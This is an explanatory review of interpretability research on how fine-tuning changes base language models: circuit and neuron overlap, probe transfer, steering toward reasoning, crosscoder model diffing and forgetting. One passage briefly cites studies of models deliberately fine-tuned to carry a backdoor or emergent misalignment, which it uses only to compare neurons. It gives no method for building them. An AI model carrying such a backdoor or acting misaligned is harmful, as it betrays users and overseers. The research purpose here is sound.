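The base and chat models share 64–66% of the top 5% of edges in their circuits, whereas random selections would share 5%. Low-anchor and high-anchor circuits in the same model share 66–71%. So replacing the base model with its chat variant changes the circuit only slightly more than replacing a low anchor number with a high one. The Jaccard similarities are 0.47–0.49 between models and 0.49–0.55 between anchors. The similarity between models would look poor without the anchor comparison.

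The comparison between low and high anchors is an imperfect baseline because it changes the anchor, which should lower the overlap, but keeps the same 100 questions, which should raise it. A repeat with the same kind of anchor and new questions would be better. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the missing third of the edges to instruction tuning.

The behaviour changed more than the edges did. In Qwen, a high anchor lowered $m$ by 2.3 in the base model and by 7.1 in the chat variant. Evidently, largely the same edges can support a much stronger bias.

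Edges also seem to be the right unit for this behaviour, since circuits made of edges recovered the effect much better than circuits made of whole heads and feed-forward blocks. Comparing only heads might have shown more stability but missed much of the mechanism.

### Testing one variant's circuit in the other

Shared edges don't guarantee that a circuit still works, so Owusu and colleagues also tested each circuit in the other variant. They ran the model on the control prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the anchored prompt. Faithfulness is the fraction of the two prompts' difference in $m$ that the circuit recovers. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full difference, and a score above 1 means it overshoots.

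The table gives faithfulness with 5% of edges. Random circuits score about zero.

| Anchor | Model tested | Its own circuit | Its own circuit for the opposite anchor | The other variant's circuit | The other variant's circuit for the opposite anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Low | Qwen chat | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 | 1.04 |
| Low | Llama base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
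| Low | Llama chat | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| High | Qwen base | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| High | Qwen chat | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| High | Llama base | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| High | Llama chat | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For high anchors, the other variant's circuit works about as well as the model's own in three of four cases. For low anchors, the other variant's circuit does much worse in three of four cases and overshoots badly in the fourth. Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning preserves the broad structure of the pathway but changes which edges matter most.

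The last column makes explanations based on instruction tuning alone less convincing. In the three cases where the other variant's low-anchor circuit does badly, its high-anchor circuit does much better. In the Qwen base model, for example, the chat variant's low-anchor circuit scores 0.29 and its high-anchor circuit 0.78. If tuning had moved the pathway, both circuits should have failed. In the Llama chat model, even the model's own low-anchor circuit gets only half the score of its high-anchor circuit. Low anchors also have about half the effect of high anchors in all four models, so the same error in measuring $m$ changes the score about twice as much.

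Owusu and colleagues also averaged faithfulness over circuits of every size, from 0.1% of edges to the whole model. On this average, circuits from the other variant score 0.90–0.99, about the same as a model's own circuits (0.92–0.97). But the average mostly reflects large circuits, because those with more than 10% of the edges make up 90% of the range. A random circuit that recovered nothing until it contained over half of the network would still score about 0.25, roughly what the random circuits scored. The 5% results are noisier but are a better test of whether a small set of connections survives.

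### Most of the selected neurons change

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) compared individual neurons in base models with those in their chat variants. For each task, they ran eight prompts that had a certain property and eight that didn't, measured every neuron at the last token, and listed the 200 neurons that differed most between the two groups. The tasks included naming capital cities and making a verb agree with its subject.

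| Model | Task | Neurons shared, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Capitals | 29 | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 39 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capitals | 58 | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Subject–verb agreement | 24 | 12.0% |

So between 71% and 88% of the neurons on each list are different after instruction tuning. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, or about 131,000 in total. Two random lists of 200 would share

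$$\frac{200 \times 200}{131{,}072} \approx 0.3$$

neurons on average. Because 80–89% of the selected Llama neurons are in the last three layers, a fairer estimate is about one. Even if every neuron on both lists came from a single layer, we would expect only about five matches. The actual overlap of 29 or 39 is far too high to be a coincidence, although most of the list changed.

Agreement has the higher overlap in Llama and capitals in Qwen, so neither task is consistently more stable. With so few prompts, these differences may reflect the choice of examples more than the abilities themselves. The listed neurons are known only to respond differently to the two groups of prompts, so turnover among them doesn't show that the components needed for the task have changed.

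### A neuron can leave the list and keep its function

Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, which seems to contradict these low overlaps. They took models fine-tuned to have known flaws, such as a backdoor or emergent misalignment, and compared each model's neurons with the same neurons in its base model.

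The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron's function partly by what the neuron adds to the model's output. That contribution is always a multiple of the same vector, so it can be clearer than what makes the neuron respond. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels, though these inputs have little in common. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

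The two findings can both be true. Suppose a neuron adds "Paris" to the residual stream when a prompt asks about France. After fine-tuning, it may still do that but fall from 150th to 250th on the list because other neurons now respond more strongly. Herring and colleagues would count it as replaced, while Shone and Dunlap would count it as reused.

However, their models are a limited guide to ordinary variants, because training a model to have one particular flaw is much narrower than training it to be a general assistant, and continued pretraining on a trillion tokens of mathematics is broader still. Comparing what each neuron adds in Llama-3.2-1B and its chat variant would show whether the neurons that are no longer on the lists kept their functions.

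### How well does a model agree with itself?

Low overlap between two variants means less if a single model doesn't use the same neurons from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measured this consistency by finding a separate circuit, containing the top 10% of components, for each of 1,000 examples of a task. They then listed the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits and calculated how much of a typical example's circuit the list covered.

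| Method | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

These are medians across models and tasks. RelP is a related method that calculates the sensitivities differently. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the circuit for one addition problem would contain about 22,900 neurons, and 3.9% means that only about 900 of those would be on the list of neurons that recur. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 75% of the examples, the figure fell below 2%.

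These percentages don't set an upper limit on how closely variants can match, because a search that averages over 1,000 problems could find the same neurons each time even if the neurons for individual problems vary. But Herring and colleagues averaged over only eight prompts on each side, so a different set of prompts might well have produced a very different list.

It's easy to see how this could make a stable model look unstable. Suppose 1,000 neurons respond about equally to a task, and each search picks 200 of them more or less at random. Two searches of the same model will share about 40 neurons, or 20%. If fine-tuning replaces half of the 1,000, a search of the variant will share about 20 neurons with the first search. Under these assumptions,

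$$\text{share of neurons retained} = \frac{\text{overlap between variants}}{\text{overlap between repeats in one model}}.$$

The next table applies this to the neuron lists for three possible results of a repeat search.

| Shared in a repeat search of one model | Llama capitals (29) | Llama agreement (39) | Qwen capitals (58) | Qwen agreement (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 48% | 65% | 97% | 40% |
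| 100 of 200 | 29% | 39% | 58% | 24% |
| 180 of 200 | 16% | 22% | 32% | 13% |

Instruction tuning replaced most of Qwen's important capital-city neurons if repeat searches share 180 neurons, but it may have left almost all of them in place if repeat searches share only 60. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires repeating the search, which would take only a few more prompts.

By the same calculation, the anchoring circuits look very stable. If we treat the 66–71% overlap between low and high anchors as what a repeat measurement would give, the 64–66% overlap between variants means that 90–100% of the edges survived.

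Choosing which units to compare involves a trade-off between consistency across examples and specificity to a task. Heads and feed-forward blocks are consistent but barely specific. Neurons were much more specific in Li and Subramani's tests. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27–29 percentage points more than disabling another task's, and circuits for unrelated tasks shared almost no neurons. A modest overlap in neurons between two variants can therefore be better evidence that they share an ability than a high overlap in feed-forward blocks, which almost every task needs.

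In place of neurons, interpretability researchers often use features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into simpler parts. Li and Subramani found that in Gemma-2-2B these features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so using them doesn't avoid the trade-off.

Their five models include the base and chat versions of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Comparing each base model's neuron circuits with its chat version's, and repeating the search in each model on new examples, would give both numbers in the formula for the same tasks and method. The method has to stay the same because, even in a single model, the neuron circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16.

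### Where instruction tuning makes its changes

Heads might look more stable than neurons because fine-tuning makes its most important changes in the neurons. *Weight Patching* offers some evidence for this. Sun and colleagues copied weights from each instruction-tuned model into its base model, one component at a time. The tasks were simple formatting instructions, such as writing in capital letters, avoiding commas or adding a title.

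A component's weights counted as helping if copying them into the base model brought its activations closer to a direction that represents the instruction in the instruction-tuned model's activations. Suppose the similarity to that direction is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the instruction-tuned one. If copying a neuron's weights raises the base model's similarity to 0.3, that neuron restores a quarter of the difference.

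For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mainly neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads severely damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone brought back little of it. Disabling the early neurons also damaged the behaviour, and restoring them brought back much more of it.

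Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons create a signal representing the instruction, heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into the required output. This pattern appears in all six tasks, although the particular neurons mostly differ between tasks. When the researchers restored 2,000 early neurons chosen for one task, that task usually improved the most. Feed-forward weights also changed more than attention weights on average.

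This would explain how a head can remain important while the neurons around it change. It would also explain some of the turnover in edges, since an edge's score depends on both the signal it carries and the head that receives it. No one has yet checked this by measuring weights, heads and edges together in the same pair of models.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards neurons, though. Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. The method would therefore miss any change in what a head makes available for copying or in how it labels earlier tokens. And because the method identifies weights whose replacement makes a difference, a component that is essential but identical in both models scores zero. The method can show where training added something to the base model, but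 not how much of the original mechanism survived.

The neuron rankings are also approximate in larger models. Testing every neuron in Llama-3.2-3B took about 25 hours, so Sun and colleagues developed a gradient-based estimate that takes six seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80% in that model but by only 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and 49% in Llama-2-13B. If researchers used the estimate on one 13B variant and the exact test on another, about half of the top neurons would seem to have changed even if the variants were identical.

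## Do directions that encode an ability in the base model still work in its variants?

The neuron lists of a base model and its chat variant overlap by only 12–29%, but the two models may still represent an ability in much the same way. A direction is a pattern spread over many neurons, so it can persist even when the most active neurons change.

Classifiers that use such directions seem to still work after fine-tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests in four base models. The classifiers worked about as well on eight variants, although the relevant direction had rotated by 17–35 degrees. It is less clear whether base models already contain the directions needed for reasoning. Researchers steered base models and closed between 4% and 91% of the gap to a reasoning model in competition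 mathematics, with the best result for a model trained with RL.

### How a direction can outlast its neurons

Suppose an ability depends on a pattern across 1,000 neurons, each contributing between 0.9 and 1.1, and fine-tuning changes every contribution by up to 0.1. The 200 strongest neurons could be completely different afterwards, but the cosine similarity between the old and new patterns (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) would still be above 0.99.

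A linear probe scores an activation vector $x$ along a learned direction $w$. The score is $w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant. A probe for harmful requests should score "How can I kill a person?" higher than "How can I kill a Python process?". Choi and colleagues used probes to find their truthful heads.

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's residual stream as it runs and observe how the output changes. One behavior they can study this way is backtracking, when a model drops one approach to a problem and tries another. To make a backtracking vector, they can average the activations from just before the model backtracks and subtract the average over the rest of its reasoning.

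Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing the property in advance. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few features, which are directions in a large learned dictionary. A sentence about a bridge in Paris might activate one feature for bridges and another for Paris.

### Probes carried from base models to variants

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both groups use the same alarming words. Each base model had two variants. One was its developer's own chat model. DeepSeek made the other by distillation, in this case SFT on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 reasoning model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to both variants.

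Tsatsos found each model's direction by subtracting its average activation on safe prompts from its average on unsafe prompts, then measured rotation as the angle between the base model's direction and the variant's. The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Base model | AUC in base | AUC in distilled variant | Rotation | AUC in chat variant | Rotation |
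|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The largest fall in AUC was 0.011, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. On a second set of prompts, held out from probe training, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts during distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

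A developer would still need to adjust these probes before reusing them. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, and the cut-off for calling a prompt unsafe carried over less well than the ranking. In the second set, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38–68% on the distilled variants.

The study also provides little evidence about abilities such as mathematics. Tsatsos didn't test whether the models use the information that the probes detect, and some of that information is just wording. On the second set, a classifier given only the text got an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.67–0.84 for the probes in the base models.

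Tsatsos compared each variant only with its base model, and a probe might work less well when trained on one variant and used on another. If distillation and chat training rotated the direction in unrelated ways, the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B variants would have directions about 47 degrees apart.

### Why a turned direction can still work

In a simplified example, each prompt is a point on a sheet of paper with a vertical line down the middle. The unsafe prompts form a round cloud centred 1.5 units to the right of the line, and the safe prompts form one centred 1.5 units to the left, both with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that labels every point to the right of the line unsafe is correct 93% of the time.

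Now rotate the two centres by 30 degrees about the middle of the sheet and leave the line where it is. Each centre is now

$$1.5 \times \cos 30^\circ \approx 1.3$$

units from the line. The classifier keeps 87% of the original separation and is correct 90% of the time, so a turn of 30 degrees costs it only three cases in a hundred.

The classifier might lose no accuracy. Suppose the unsafe cloud moves straight up by 0.87 units and the safe cloud moves straight down by the same distance. The direction from one centre to the other has again turned by 30 degrees, but the classifier is exactly as accurate as before because it doesn't use vertical position.

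Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so they can change in many ways without affecting a probe. Tsatsos calculated that, if the clouds were round and rotation were the only problem, the base model's probe would keep 82–86% of the separation that a newly trained probe finds in the distilled variant. It actually kept 88–98%. The prompts were also slightly easier to separate in the variants. New probes trained on the variants had higher AUCs than the base models' probes in all eight cases.

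Tsatsos left out variants trained with RL alone because those available had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the distilled variants.

### Steering a base model to reason

Steering can show whether a base model is able to use a direction. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to try to make base models reason like variants that write long chains of reasoning.

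They first collected sentences written by each reasoning model and used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort them into types of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's sentences. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen reasoning text.

The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the reasoning model's activations indicated a particular type of step, the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations, without changing its weights.

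The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the improvement from steering divided by the difference in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek distilled | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 4% |
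| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek distilled | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (RL) | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most of the reasoning mechanisms and that RL mainly teaches a model when to use them. The QwQ result supports this, but much of the improvement didn't depend on timing. The general vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. Adding the specialised vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, so choosing the right moments added about seven points. That is not a large margin, since the same base model's starting score differs by four points between the last two rows.

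The reasoning model also influenced which tokens were chosen, as well as when steering was applied. At each steered token, the procedure tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. When the researchers replaced the specialised vectors with random ones, accuracy was only 77.2%, which suggests that this selection isn't enough by itself. But it could still have brought some of the reasoning model's knowledge into the answers.

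### A direction the base model has but doesn't use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, got a different result for backtracking. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek-distilled variant on the same reasoning text and calculated a backtracking vector from each model's activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

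Adding either vector made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but did not have this effect in the base model. The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, but it caused backtracking only in the distilled model. A probe could find the same direction in both models and would miss this difference.

The two studies used different kinds of vector, which may explain some of the disagreement. Ward and colleagues averaged existing activations, while Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to produce the reasoning model's text. Training could find a vector that works in the base model even when the averaged one doesn't. The choice of model matters too, because Llama-3.1-8B is also the model on which Venhoff and colleagues recovered the least on MATH500.

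Ward and colleagues studied only this pair of models. They also found that the direction was active in much of the text without backtracking, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained to improve reasoning in one variant often keep part of their effect when researchers insert them into a closely matched model.

### Two words that do the work of RL

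Some base models need much less help than a set of trained vectors provides. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. Starting the answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL variant. In Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

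RL made the same openings more common. In Olmo-3-7B, the probability of the effective opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the base and RL models made similar predictions when given the same text. This is strong evidence that, in these models, RL mostly made existing reasoning more likely to appear. This evidence is also simpler than the steering evidence because no reasoning model guided the answers.

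The definition of a base model matters here, though, because Olmo's developers had included artificial reasoning examples in the later part of pretraining. 83% of them began with "Okay". When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and repeated the later training, starting an answer with "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay" had. So the base model hadn't picked up this way of reasoning from ordinary web text alone.

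They found no effective opening for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which also failed to backtrack when Ward and colleagues steered it. Their comparisons cover only RL applied directly to a base model, so they warn that training in several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

### What a constant vector can teach

Venhoff and colleagues' general vector was the same for every problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that most fine-tuning for a single task amounts to little more than this. They split the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations $h$ on an input $x$ into an average and a remainder:

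$$h^{\text{adapted}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = \bar{F} + \tilde{F}(x).$$

Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA variants of 18 models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, then replaced everything LoRA added with its average, which is the same for every input. The models kept 85% of the improvement from training.

Gröger and colleagues also trained a constant vector for each layer without LoRA. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% before any training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors have about 40,000 trainable parameters, while LoRA has 9.2 million. Because the vectors are the same for every question, the model must rely on its original weights to tell questions apart. They conclude that the model already had the ability and that training only activated it.

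However, a constant vector can also store new information. The researchers invented arbitrary rules, such as a lookup table that the model couldn't have learned earlier, and constant vectors learned them just as well as LoRA did. Matching LoRA with a constant vector therefore doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability. Gröger and colleagues also propose testing whether the improvement extends to inputs that weren't in the training data, which it doesn't for a lookup table.

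The average isn't always essential. When the researchers removed it from the LoRA variants, 61–84% of the improvement on the 17 tasks remained, depending on the removal method. Of the 18 models, 14 had already been instruction-tuned, but the three base models gave much the same result as the others.

If chat or mathematics training also adds nearly the same vector on every subject, that could help explain why Jin and colleagues' masks for mathematics and science look so similar. One could test this by subtracting the average difference over a broad set of texts before selecting the top channels.

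### One dictionary for two models

Probes and steering vectors test one direction at a time. To compare thousands at once, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and apply it to a variant. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B in 2024. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. This method worked poorly for an early Gemma model. A 2026 study of three other model families found that the features remained relevant in the chat models but became active in different situations.

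A base model's dictionary can't include features that appear only after fine-tuning. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that can, the crosscoder, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. Each feature $j$ has one activity level $f_j$ for a given text but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

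If the two vectors $d_j$ have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, so about 99% were shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts differently from the base model.

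### Features wrongly labelled as new

Even the count of a few thousand apparently new features may be too high. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual way of training a crosscoder can make features look new when they aren't.

The problem is the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive. The penalty for each feature is its activity multiplied by the combined length of its base-model and chat-model vectors. If a feature is present but weak in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base-model vector to zero, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

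The penalty can also split one shared feature into two. Suppose the feature's vector has length 1 in each model, for a total penalty of 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each of length 1, would describe the same activations with the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues instead used BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. The split uses up two of those active features, while the shared version uses one. They trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 features, on Gemma-2-2B and its chat variant. They called a feature shared if the shorter of its two vectors was at least 80% as long as the longer one, and specific to one model if the other model's vector was at most 20% as long.

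| Type of feature | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 (73%) | 62,373 (85%) |
| Chat only | 3,176 (4.3%) | 134 (0.2%) |
| Base only | 1,437 (1.9%) | 5 (less than 0.01%) |
| In between | 15,546 (21%) | 11,216 (15%) |

To check the chat-only features, the researchers measured how well each one's chat vector could explain the base model's activations. About two-thirds of those from the L1 version were substantially present in the base model. In four other pairs of models, the share of false "new" features ranged from 49.5% to 98.3%. This may help explain why Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and hard to interpret.

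The 134 features that BatchTopK labelled chat-only are easier to understand. They include features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing a request. None of these examples is a skill like arithmetic. BatchTopK found no new features in a medical variant or in one trained with RL on reasoning, although both started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

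BatchTopK, however, has the opposite bias, toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favors it over a new feature that reduces the error by 1 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a design that counters this bias by reserving 10% of the dictionary for features with identical directions in both models, which leaves the rest freer to describe differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where differences are small and easy to miss.

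A shared feature may also have changed between the two models. In the BatchTopK version, only 61% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the models, so the other 39% differed in direction by at least 26 degrees. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text.

The dictionary also misses a lot. When the researchers used all its features to convert the base model's activations into the chat model's, they removed only 59% of the difference in predictions over full responses. The "85% shared" figure therefore describes only the dictionary and doesn't measure everything the two models have in common.

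These comparisons all pair a model with its fine-tuned version. But a crosscoder can cover more than two models, so researchers could train one on the Qwen2.5 base model and its mathematics and code variants. They could then check whether each feature active during mathematics has the same direction in both variants, and steer with it to see whether it has the same effect in both.

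## When fine-tuning weakens an ability, are its components damaged or unused?

Training a neural network on something new can make it much worse at things it could do before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. Fine-tuned language models have the same problem. For example, Qwen2.5-Math is worse than the chat variant at science questions in Arabic, and Jin and colleagues tried to reverse this loss by copying weights between the two.

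When fine-tuning weakens an ability, it may have overwritten the components that the ability depended on, or those components may still work but the rest of the network no longer uses their output or outweighs it. The evidence suggests that sudden losses mostly occur while the components still work, though long training also does slower, lasting damage. Most of this evidence comes from tests of facts and simple procedures, so it is less certain that the same holds for mathematics or code.

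### What each explanation predicts

Retraining can help show whether the components are damaged or unused. If fine-tuning overwrote the components for counting letters, the model should need about as much training to count letters again as a similar model that never could. If the components are intact, a little retraining should be enough, because the model only has to start using them again. The comparison with a similar model is essential because related skills can also make counting letters quick to relearn, even if the original components are gone.

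A stricter test is possible for facts. Researchers can retrain a model on half of the birthdays it has forgotten, then test it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so above-chance accuracy on the second half must come from information that was still in the network. The same approach is less conclusive for mathematics, because practice on some problems improves performance on others.

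The distinction also affects how to read the overlap between masks. If a variant has stopped using its arithmetic heads, ablating them will do nothing, so a new search will leave them out. The overlap with the base model's mask will then be low even if the heads haven't changed.

### Models with a known procedure

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provided early controlled evidence in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled some with Tracr, a program that converts a short algorithm directly into weights, and trained others on strings generated by a formal grammar.

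In one experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. Nearly all the pretraining examples involved counting *a*, and only one in a thousand involved counting *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

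The fine-tuned model did badly when asked to count *a*. To see whether the old procedure was still there, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved its answers about *a*. Removing 5–15 neurons restored much of the ability, while accuracy on *b* fell. They call this kind of small, removable change from fine-tuning a wrapper, because it alters the output of an otherwise intact procedure. Choosing neurons by their effect on the old task is a weak form of retraining, but it's hard to see how deleting so few could build a counting procedure from nothing.

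In most of the fine-tuned models, a linear probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the internal activations, and its accuracy varied across layers much as it did in the original model. The pruning result shows that the count could still determine the answer once the wrapper was removed.

Models also relearned the old ability faster than a comparison model learned it for the first time. Models that had seen many examples of *b* in pretraining relearned to count *a* in 100–1,000 steps, while those that had seen few took about 3,000. The comparison model, which had only learned to count *b*, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the larger of two learning rates. For the models that had seen few examples, the difference is not very large, so the pruning is stronger evidence than the speed of relearning.

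Jain and colleagues also tested language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of this retraining, two of the fine-tuned models and a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining each included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 56% and 44%, and the control was at 31%. After 300 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%.

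The artificial design of these experiments makes wrappers more likely. The researchers wrote the fine-tuning data so that a tiny adjustment to an old procedure would solve the new task. A developer who trains a model on code has no reason to expect this. The researchers also used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, and at the higher of these rates, the probes sometimes failed to recover the old count. Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens is a far more severe test than any in the study.

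### Facts that come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases in which performance falls but the knowledge remains. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

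Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out what the model had kept, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during those first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. At the end of training, after 62,500 steps, the model got about 20% right without retraining, but a retrained copy got 96%. The retraining data didn't include the facts being tested, so almost all of those facts must have survived.

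This shows that the facts were still stored, but not that they were easy to recover, because the retraining used half of the old questions. Zheng and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss by freezing the model's bottom layers during later training. This raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%. That was twice the best result from other methods that kept no old data, but well short of what the model had stored.

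They saw a similar pattern in an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained on eight tasks one after another. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again while the model trained on a different one. Training on other tasks is unlikely to have rebuilt the lost ability from nothing. The model may often have lost and regained something as simple as the expected answer format.

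### How one shift can hide many facts

It is puzzling that 150 steps can make thousands of unrelated facts disappear. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. They split the change in the model's answer scores for an old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(\text{after}) - z_a(\text{before}) = c + v_a.$$

Here $c$ is the average change over all old facts of the same type, such as people's home towns, and $v_a$ is the part specific to this fact.

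Suppose a model is asked which city a person comes from. It gives Boston, the right answer, a score of 5, Denver 3, and Lyon 2. The developer then trains it on new people who all come from French cities, which adds 4 to Lyon's score whoever the question is about. Lyon now wins with 6, but Boston still beats Denver, and subtracting 4 from Lyon's score restores the right answer. If training had instead lowered Boston's score for this one person, no correction shared by all the facts would restore that score.

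Palit and colleagues tested this in a small transformer trained on biographies. The answers for the new people came from a set that didn't include many of the old answers. Recall of the old facts with those missing answers collapsed, partly recovered without any retraining on them, and then slowly declined. Subtracting $c$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

The recovery involves normalisation, which rescales the activations to a fixed size. If every person's activations share a large shift, rescaling shrinks the information that distinguishes one person from another. This doesn't matter early in training, because the model is still learning which group of answers to choose from. Once it has to give each new person the right answer, the shift makes that harder, so training reduces the shift and the model can recall the old facts again.

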